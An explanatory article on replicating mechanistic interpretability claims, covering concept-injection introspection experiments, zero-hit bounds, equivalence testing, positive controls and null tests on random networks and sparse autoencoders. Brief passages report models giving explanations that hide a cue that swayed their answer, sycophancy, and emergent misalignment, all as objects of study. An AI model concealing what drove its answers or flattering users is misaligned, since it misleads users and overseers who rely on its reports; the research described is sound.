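# Replicating claims about the inner workings of language models: null tests, preregistration and automated judges

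## What a replication of a mechanistic claim tests

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field typically make mechanistic claims, which are statements that a specific part of a model, or a direction in its activations, causes a specific behaviour. They have made such claims about how language models recall facts, copy patterns, refuse requests and describe their own internal states. Replicating a claim means testing it again with something changed to see whether it holds.

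The field has reason to do this. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from more than a dozen institutions, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They list interpretations that looked convincing and later proved false, and cases where two methods gave different accounts of the same phenomenon.

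### Reading and changing a model's insides

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can record these activations and change them before the next layer uses them.

An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows what altering them looks like. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model can tell that somebody has planted a concept in its activations. Take the concept "ocean". Lindsey's recipe is to give the model the prompt "Tell me about ocean", record the activations at one layer just before the reply begins, and subtract the average activations for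 the same prompt with other words in it:

v = h(ocean) − average of h(other words)

The difference v is a direction that stands for "ocean". Adding it to the activations while the model writes makes it a steering vector:

h′ = h + α·v

Here α is the steering strength. With the vector in place, Lindsey tells the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. One reply under the "ocean" vector was: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure, since the model answered no even though the vector had plainly changed the text.

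A probe, another tool for studying the same concept, is a small classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether the concept is present. Even if a probe could identify passages about the sea almost perfectly from the activations at some middle layer, that would show only a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that the model may not use the information that the probe finds.

Activation patching tests for causes. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies activations from one run into the other, one part at a time. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, the prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", and the parts that matter are those whose replacement moves the answer from Paris towards Rome. The method can't detect parts that handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. To apply this to the ocean experiment,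 a researcher would copy activations from a steered run into an unsteered one to find which of them turn a "no" into a "yes".

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a very large set of features, few of them active at once. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "ocean". The label is a guess until somebody tests it. The rebuilding also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

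### From internal state to headline

Getting from a vector at one layer to a claim such as "language models can detect injected thoughts" takes several steps, and each can introduce a different error.

| Link | In the "ocean" example | Error that can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal claim | A representation of the model's own state causes it to report an injected thought | Another mechanism produces the same replies |
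| Intervention | Add the ocean vector at one layer and one strength | The vector carries something other than "ocean", or has the wrong strength |
| Generated text | The model's reply | The reply hides a signal that exists inside, or the model infers the answer from its own earlier words |
| Judge's verdict | A second language model passes or fails the reply | The judge passes text that does not meet the claim |
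| Summary rate | The share of passes over many concepts | The best setting stands in for all settings |

The gap at the top of the chain is the hardest to close by repeating experiments. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately but disputes what that detection involves. The model could be representing its own state, or it could merely be sensitive to irregularity and put this into words afterwards. Both explanations predict the same replies, so even a faithful rerun of the behavioural test will not separate them. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate a representation of the model's own state.

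A researcher has to show that the injected vector has the effect its name implies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) checked their vectors before using them and found that the model spontaneously began to talk about cats under the "cat" vector. Without such a check, a null result may only mean that the intervention failed to inject the concept. A replication can also miss the effect by injecting the vector too weakly or too strongly. Lindsey found that models typically deny any injection when the vector is weak, and that they lose track of the question or produce garbled text when it is very strong.

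Lindsey's vector stays on while the model writes its reply, so the model could start writing about waves and then infer from its own words that the concept of the sea had been injected. Lindsey therefore accepts a reply only if it reports the injection before it names the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues went further and removed the vector before they asked the question.

Lindsey's judge was another Claude model, which checked four conditions: that the reply said yes, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the word, and was coherent. The calm-ocean reply fails the first condition, but a rubric that checked only for the concept would pass it. Judges can also pass text that the vector has garbled.

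Lindsey tried many layers and several strengths, and the success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from the best combination. The highest of many noisy rates tends to overstate the true rate at that setting. Someone who fixes one layer and one strength in advance should expect a lower rate even if the claim is true.

### Four ways to test a claim again

Scientists do not agree on what to call a repeated study. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, sorts repeated studies by whether the data and the analysis are the same or different, and names each of the four combinations. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions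 of "reproducibility" and "replicability" after a standards body asked it to harmonise them with other fields. In interpretability, the model under study can also change, which a classification based only on data and analysis does not show.

The most modest test is a reproduction, which reruns the original code on the same data and model. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) says that in many cases the numbers should agree almost to the last bit. Language-model experiments often cannot meet that standard, because the model draws its words at random and success rates shift a little from run to run. Larger gaps point to a fault in the record, such as a missing setting, a different software version or a mistake in the evaluation. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes one such gap. An automated reviewer reran a study of a circuit, meaning a set of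 components that together perform a task, and recovered an overlapping set of components. But the score for how well the circuit matched the model was 0.72 in all three evaluation runs, compared with 0.66 in the original. Although the new score is higher, the discrepancy casts doubt on the original evaluation procedure. Even a successful reproduction doesn't show that a result is correct, because a flawed analysis can give the same wrong number again. Software is making reproductions easier to run. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for interpretability studies and demonstrates it by reproducing two established ones.

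A replication on the same model changes something else, such as the fifty words Lindsey used, the wording of the question, or the code for the vector. If it fails, a difference between models can't be the reason. Either the original result was a fluke or an artefact, or the new study missed a real effect (the chance of this depends on its statistical power), or the effect depends on some detail that the new study changed. That detail could well be the wording of the prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which repeats Lindsey's experiment on open-source models with extra controls, finds the set-up highly sensitive to it.

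Repeating an experiment on another model tests how widely a claim holds. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) first tries to reproduce an earlier finding that a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) determine whether a model states a known fact or repeats a false statement from its prompt. It then runs the experiment on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with altered prompts.

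Whether a replication fails at this stage depends on what "the same mechanism" means in two different networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five answers. Two components may perform the same function, form at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott then examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs each of four small models of different sizes. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in nearly all runs, but their location varied, even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The study measured where the heads attend but not their effect on the output, so it bears only on timing and position. It still gives a reason not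 to copy a layer number from one model to the next, since a null result at the copied layer may refute only a claim about position, which the original paper may never have made.

The remaining option is to test the claim by another method. Sharkey and colleagues hold that a hypothesis is refuted if a second method yields a different description of the same component. That is right when both methods measure the same thing, but they often don't. In the default condition of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, an injection raised the probability that the model answers "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change that a study of sampled replies would have missed. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would output if processing stopped there. The logit lens revealed a clear signal that faded in the last few layers. The two methods disagree,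 and the sensible reading is that they test different claims, one that the information exists inside the model and the other that the model reports it.

### Closed models and ambiguous failures

Lindsey tested only Claude models, which are closed, meaning that the public can exchange text with them but cannot download them. The GPT-4 autoencoder result also comes from a closed model. The companies that train the most capable systems employ interpretability researchers who can examine those systems' internals, and competition gives the companies a motive to deny outsiders the same access. Capability matters to Lindsey's claim, since the two most capable models in the study generally did best.

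Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of no closed model whose provider gives access to its internal states. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, they conclude that outsiders cannot do mechanistic research on closed models, and can only sometimes do it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because some questions also require the training data or code. Providers also retire closed models, after which work on them can no longer be replicated.

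An outsider who doubts Lindsey's result must therefore test a different model, and other parts of the experiment tend to change too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They also built their vectors differently, injected them across 22 layers instead of one, and measured probabilities instead of judging replies. They found an effect, but if they hadn't, any of these changes could have been the reason.

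Nosek and Errington (2020) point out in *What is replication?* that a failed replication may mean that the original was a false positive, that the new study is a false negative, or that the claim holds only under conditions nobody had identified. Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that nerves act on the heart through a chemical. Other researchers failed to repeat it, and so did Loewi. The season turned out to explain the failures, because Loewi had first used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond much less to the chemical.

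Whether a result in language models replicates can depend on the model and prompt used. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their models a document explaining how a model might detect an injection. The document raised accuracy in the Qwen model but cut it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama-3.3-70B. A team that had tried only Llama, with only that prompt, would have reported a clear failure.

Some invented numbers show how much evidence the change of model costs. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds. Let p be the chance that a replication detects a real effect, and e the chance that a true claim extends to the model under test. Assume that the replication never finds an effect if the claim is false. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true of the original model is

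(1 − ep) / (2 − ep)

If p is 0.8, a failed replication on the original model (where e is 1) lowers the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 17%. A failure on another model, where e is 0.5, lowers it only to 38%.

The value of e depends partly on the wording of the original claim. Nosek and Errington count a study as a replication only if a negative outcome would lower confidence in the claim; otherwise, they consider it a test of generalizability. Lindsey writes that models can notice injected concepts in certain scenarios, but that this ability is unreliable and depends on context and post-training. A null result on a 32-billion-parameter open model barely lowers confidence in a claim with that many conditions. The positive result on Qwen is easier to interpret because it shows that the effect is not limited to Anthropic's models or code, although it doesn't test the 20% figure for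 Claude Opus 4.1.

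## How much a null result shows

Suppose a team repeats Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on an open-weight model. It injects two concepts at five strengths, words the question in two ways, and samples 20 replies for each of the 20 combinations. None of the 400 replies passes. To interpret this null result, the team needs to know how high the model's true success rate could be and still plausibly produce 400 failures.

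### What zero hits rule out

If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate it with a radiology contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent, so the absence of reactions doesn't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events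 that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. They give the approximation for n above 30, and the exact formula covers smaller samples.

For 400 trials, the bound is about 0.75%, far below the 20% that Lindsey reported for Claude Opus 4.1. But Lindsey's figure is for the best combination of layer and strength, while the 0.75% bound applies to the average over all the combinations in the sweep.

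| Where the effect might be | Observations that bear on it | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everywhere, at the same rate | 400 trials | 0.75% |
| At one strength, for both concepts and both wordings | 80 trials | 3.7% |
| In a single combination | 20 trials | 13.9% |
| In some share of all concepts | 2 concepts | 77.6% |

If one combination succeeded 13.9% of the time and the other 19 always failed, the average success rate would be 0.7%, so the bounds for the whole sweep and for a single combination are consistent. The team does not need to know which combination might work, because the other 380 trials would fail in any case.

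Twenty trials are enough to count against an effect as large as Lindsey's. If one combination had a true success rate of 20%, all twenty trials would fail only about 1% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, they would all fail 36% of the time. More trials at the tested settings would not show whether the effect occurs at a layer or strength the team left out.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler and his co-authors show this with a case from one of their families, in which a newborn was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate equals its upper bound of 0.023%, the child has a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With their own estimate of the rate, which draws on what experts knew about the test, the chance is 5.3%. The upper bound is a cautious figure for the false-positive rate, but using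 it understates the child's risk. Similarly, when the control runs in a steering experiment yield no false alarms, treating the upper bound on the false-alarm rate as the actual rate can lead researchers to undervalue the genuine hits.

### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes independent trials, and whether the 400 replies count as independent depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated replies to the same prompt, each in a fresh context, may be independent draws from one model's output distribution. They are still not comparable to answers from different people. If the team wants to know how often this model reports this vector at this strength, each reply counts as a trial. If it wants to know whether the model can report injected concepts in general, it has a sample of only two concepts. Even if the model could report 78% of concepts, it would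 fail on both of two randomly chosen concepts about one time in twenty.

Concepts differ in how easily they can be steered. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which many behaviours resisted steering even after researchers tried every layer and strength.

Counting dependent observations as independent ones is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in a single run. The packets all share the same layout and random seed, so the run is "one experimental unit, observed a million times". An interpretability study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), applies the same reasoning to 195 rows of results from only 75 prompts. Replies to one prompt share its topic and difficulty, so the study computes most of its statistics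 per prompt. It discloses that one set of tests still uses the rows, which makes the nominal sample size about two and a half times what its own per-prompt rule would give.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If each cluster contains m observations and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by

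design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

In the sweep, each concept is a cluster of 200 replies. With ρ = 0.01, the 400 replies are equivalent to about 134 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.75% to roughly 2.2%. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 19, and the bound is roughly 15%. These figures are approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average. The team also can't estimate ρ from 400 identical failures, because nothing in the data varies, so it would have to take ρ from a pilot study or from a model that sometimes succeeds.

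Repeated runs provide even less information if the model always chooses its most probable next token. Twenty runs of one prompt then give the same reply, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, so each combination counts as one trial. The team could learn more about concepts by sampling one reply for each of 400 randomly chosen concepts. The 0.75% bound would then apply to the average over concepts, but only at the setting used.

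### Effects too small to matter

Many experiments produce some hits in both the steered runs and the control runs, so researchers compare the two with a significance test. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

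A test may miss a real effect because it lacks power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. If at least one hit counts as detection, the sweep's 20 trials of a single combination have 99% power to detect a success rate of 20%, 64% power for a rate of 5% and 33% for a rate of 2%. Calling an experiment well powered is therefore meaningless without stating the effect size it should detect.

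In equivalence testing, the researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, Δ, before collecting data, then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true effect is −Δ or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is Δ or higher. If both tests reject their hypotheses, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies between −Δ and Δ and treat it as practically zero. If the data are consistent with both zero and an effect of at least Δ in either direction, the result is undetermined, which can easily happen in a small replication.

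*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) works through an invented trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. On a 100 mm scale, pain falls by 2.30 mm in the meditation group and 0.39 mm in the control group, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.10). Patients begin to feel slightly better when pain falls by about 9 mm. An equivalence test rejects a difference that large, which shows that any effect of meditation is too small for patients to notice.

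Ruling out smaller differences requires larger samples. According to Lakens, a study needs 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out differences of half a standard deviation or more, assuming the true difference is zero. For a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs 1,713 per group.

If theory gives no value for Δ, a replication can take it from the original study. Lakens describes an experiment in which people who had seen organic food judged others more harshly. A much larger replication found almost no difference. It set Δ at the effect that the original, with about 21 people per group, had a 33% chance of detecting, and it could reject effects that large. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which replicates a study of electrical brain stimulation, explains that if the true effect is smaller than a Δ set this way, the odds were at least two to one against the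 original study detecting it. An effect may still exist, but the original was poor evidence for it.

In concept injection, only an increase in correct reports supports the claim, so a single one-sided test is enough. The zero-hit bound already provides one, since 0 hits in 20 trials rejects any rate above 13.9% in that combination. Whether rejecting those rates is enough depends on why someone cares about the claim. A developer who wants to use self-reports as a safety monitor might have no use for a rate below 50%. A rate of 1% would matter to a philosopher who asks whether models have any access to their own states, provided it clearly exceeded the false-alarm rate.

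To interpret a null result, some authors report only the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail silently, does this for six null comparisons. The smallest detectable effects run from about 17 to 23 percentage points, and the study concludes that none of the nulls shows equivalence. For at least one comparison, this understates what the data show. Agents given localised advice completed 2.6 points fewer tasks than agents given a generic caution (95% interval −11.4 to +6.1). The interval excludes a gain of 10 points, even though the stated detection limit is 18. Harms and Lakens advise against reasoning from power after a null result because an equivalence test uses the data the study obtained.

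An effect of exactly zero can also mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused the answer. Each question comes with a sentence claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong option. Three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue, but their explanations rarely mention it. Eftekharizadeh then edits the models' activations and looks for changes in the explanation. If the model always picks its most probable token, an edit can shift all the probabilities without changing the text. Eftekharizadeh therefore bases claims of equivalence only on the probabilities.

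### Why a null needs a positive control

These calculations assume that the experiment works. If the code adds the vector at the wrong position, 4,000 trials will find no effect, just as 400 would. The upper bound will shrink to 0.07%, but the result still won't be evidence about the model. Researchers usually check whether an experiment could have detected anything by running a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to exist.

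Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that no vector could pass the first version of their test. The test was meant to show whether a steering vector against sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) works because of its content or merely because it disturbs the model. To pass, the vector had to outperform three families of random vectors at a significance level of 0.01. The first version used 100 random vectors per family. With 100 comparisons, a p-value cannot fall below 1/101, and the correction for three families triples it, so the lowest possible corrected p-value was 0.0297.

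The researchers raised the number to 320 per family, and the sycophancy vector still failed. To see whether any vector could pass, they tried one that makes a model continue in French, and it met the full criterion in two models. Part of the criterion concerns the items on which a vector works worst, and the researchers had never measured how often that part would detect a weaker effect. They call the sycophancy vector's result on that part "a failure to establish, not evidence of absence".

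A positive control can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines 405 sparse-autoencoder features from two small Pythia models. Each feature had a label based on the words that tend to follow when it is active. The test was to remove the feature and check whether the model became worse at predicting those words in particular. This happened for 45% of the features and for 0.5% of comparable features with other labels. The remaining 55% might have wrong labels, or the test might have missed their effects.

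To check how much a null result shows, the study removed directions computed to influence the words in question. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them, so a feature that failed the test in that model probably doesn't have an effect that strong. In the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so a null result from that model can't be interpreted. The 90% figure applies only to directions chosen for their influence on the output. Ordinary features may have weaker effects that the same test would miss.

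A positive control should therefore resemble the claimed effect in size and pass through the same steps. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked that their "cat" vector made the model talk about cats, which showed that the injection worked. Giving the judge a correct reply written by a person would test the judge. Neither check shows that the experiment would detect a model that notices injections. To test that, a team could train a model to report injections and run it through the same code, prompts and judge.

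### When several nulls agree

Researchers often support a null by running more tests, and the value of the extra tests depends on what they share. Let c be the chance of a fault that hides a real effect from all of them, such as a bug in common code. If there is no such fault, assume that k tests with powers w1 to wk miss the effect independently. Then

P(all miss a real effect) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − w1) × … × (1 − wk)

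| Tests, each with power 0.8 | No shared fault | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Three tests that share no fault would all miss a real effect 0.8% of the time. A 10% chance of a shared fault raises this to 10.7%, and no number of further tests can bring it below 10%. Suppose a reader gives the claim even odds and assumes that the tests never find an effect that isn't there. After three null results, that reader would be about 1% confident in the claim if the tests share no fault, and about 10% confident if there is a 10% chance that they do. A positive control that lowers the chance of a shared fault from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk of missing a real effect more than any number of extra tests.

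Repeating the test at a second steering strength guards against a null result caused by steering too weakly or too strongly, but not against one caused by a bad vector, a bug or a faulty judge.

Testing a second layer guards against having looked in the wrong place, provided that it is some distance from the first. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses mappings between adjacent layers as positive controls in protein language models, and they passed in every evaluation. If two tests each miss a real effect 20% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.9, both miss it 18.4% of the time, compared with 4% for independent tests.

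A second method can escape a fault that lies in the logic of the first. Removing a component may change nothing because other components take over its work, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. Repeating the removal with more data or better code will give the same null. In the study of Pythia features, a second test switched each feature on where it is normally silent. This test supported 65% of the features, compared with 45% for removal, and 70% passed at least one of the two. Removal alone would have left a quarter of the features looking inert when another test supported them. (Accepting either test also gives a false positive two chances.)

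A second implementation protects against bugs in the first. In an early version of one of Eftekharizadeh's tests, deleting the cue shifted the position of everything after it, which made the comparison invalid. Rerunning that code would have repeated the error, but reimplementing the test from a description of the method might have avoided it.

A second model protects against peculiarities of the first, although the two experiments may still share a prompt and a judge.

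Eftekharizadeh's study tries three methods on one question. The first looked for a few components that carry the cue's influence on the explanation, but the signal was too weak for the test to pass its own power check. The second copied activations from the answering step into the explaining step. The explanation shifted by almost the same amount whichever option the cue had named (0.194 and 0.189), so the shift had little to do with the cue. The third edited a direction that encodes the cue, and none of the three main models passed the test. The edit had a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it.

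Eftekharizadeh concludes only that an influence of the cue on the explanation is "not established", which seems right. The methods failed for different reasons, which makes a single technical fault less likely. But the first failure is uninformative because the test lacked power. All three methods also use the same kind of question and measure their effects from the explanation prompt. They would therefore miss an influence that appears only with other kinds of question or later in the explanation.

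### Averages over several models

When a team averages results over several models, the average can be near zero even if one model shows a large effect. Success rates can't be negative, so an average of 1% over ten models still allows a rate of up to 10% in one of them. If effects can go in either direction, an average of zero sets no limit on the effect in any one model, because one could gain 30 points while another loses 30.

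The same intervention can have opposite effects on different models. The document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their models helped Qwen and hurt Llama. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested steering methods on 36 models from 14 families and found large differences, with some families showing no improvement or getting worse even after extensive tuning. Averages over prompts can also hide opposite effects within a single model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering moved the average in the intended direction but moved 29 to 43% of individual samples the other way.

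Eftekharizadeh reports each model separately, as do Luo and his co-authors. After the three main models had failed, Eftekharizadeh tested a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, and it passed on one measure. But the edits along the cue direction differed in size from those along the control direction, so the pass is weak evidence that the cue had an influence. Averaging the results across models would have hidden both the pass and this difference in size.

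Even null results from many models are weak evidence about models in general. If ten models drawn at random all lack an effect, up to 26% of the models they were drawn from could still have it, by the formula for zero hits in ten trials. Researchers rarely draw models at random, and they often test far fewer than ten. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only.

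## Tests on networks, features and directions that carry no signal

A positive control shows whether an experiment can find an effect that exists. To check whether it also finds effects that don't exist, researchers can run the whole analysis on something that lacks the mechanism. In the best-known case, from brain imaging, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time. They found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places at once without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

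Adebayo and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. Some kinds of map still looked plausible after the researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for probes called the control task, in which a probe has to learn an arbitrary label for each word. If the probe learns these labels as easily as parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence that the model represents them.

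### Probing a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, that has random weights and so has learned nothing about language. The experiment feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and searches every layer for directions that correlate with whether the review is favourable. Without a correction for the number of tests, some directions correlate significantly at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

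A standard correction would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it can be genuine. The random layers scramble input words such as "awful" without erasing them, so a classifier can learn to recover them. This doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

Comparing the probe with random guessing can't expose this mistake, but comparing it with probes on random networks can. Let T be the score of the analysis on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher builds B random versions of the model and reruns the whole analysis on each, which gives the scores T₁ to T_B. Then

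p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. It also means p can't fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. The same kind of minimum made the first version of SteerCheck impossible to pass.

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beats guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differs significantly from the random networks. This null result is weak, because the trained model's advantage over the random networks grows in the later layers and might be significant with a larger sample.

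The second task is to predict parts of speech. Here only the middle layers of BERT still beat the random networks. The test measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still contain part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers.

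For the third task, a probe estimates the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names in Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, so the probe accounts for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. R² falls to about 0.38 after the embeddings pass through random layers. The probe does slightly better with trained layers than with random ones early in the model, and by the end the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

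In the Pythia test, the random versions kept the trained embeddings, and the conclusion depends on that choice. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they would have credited the layers above with any spatial structure the embeddings had learned. Researchers can also build null models by randomising a single layer, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. Shuffled labels show how well a probe can do when there is no relation to learn, whereas random weights show how well it can do when the network is untrained.

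### Features in an untrained transformer

Researchers can fool themselves more easily with a sparse autoencoder than with a probe, because it produces thousands of features and they can read a meaning into each. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. In one version, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training, which Pythia's developers had published. For comparison, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each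 time it appeared.

A Llama model described what seemed to activate each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used the description to judge which marked words actually activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other than to the noise version on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

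The trained model had a clearer advantage in the smallest networks. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the same kind of score did well at separating trained one-layer transformers from random ones. A researcher who validated the score on a small model, then relied on it for a large one, would therefore have been misled.

Unlike the salmon, these random transformers still process text. Most words are rare, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates only on "Tuesday", and a feature like that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, where features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer.

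The autoencoders had thus found different things in trained and random models, but the description score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues cite further support from a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike rare words, need not be sparse in the input. The problem may therefore be specific to language, or at least to data with many rare and meaningful parts.

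The spread over tokens doesn't measure meaning either, since it was consistently high in the noise version, where the features had nothing to represent. It can show that a feature is more than a word detector, but not what the feature is for.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. But they began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer.

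They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, each with the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once. To measure reconstruction, they used

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

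They also checked whether each true feature had a close match among the directions that the autoencoder learned.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 that they are at right angles). The fourth design, TopK, which allows the same number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

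Korznikov and colleagues then made some features common and others very rare, as in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. With the frequencies they chose, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which explains much of this result. An autoencoder can learn those features, approximate the rest and still reconstruct the data well.

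The 7–9% figure shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct well without finding the right features. It does not estimate how many features autoencoders find in language models, because the result changed completely with the design and the artificial features were independent of each other, whereas real features presumably occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make features harder to recover.

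Nobody knows the true features of real activations, which in this study came mainly from Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that could learn only part of the task. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones. They froze the decoder at random directions in one baseline and the encoder at random values in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

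In the headline results, the baselines scored almost the same as trained autoencoders. For describing features, the baseline scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoder 0.90. When a probe had to recognise a concept from one feature, its accuracy was 0.69 with the baseline and 0.72 with the trained autoencoder. On a test of causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. This test swaps some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and a perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

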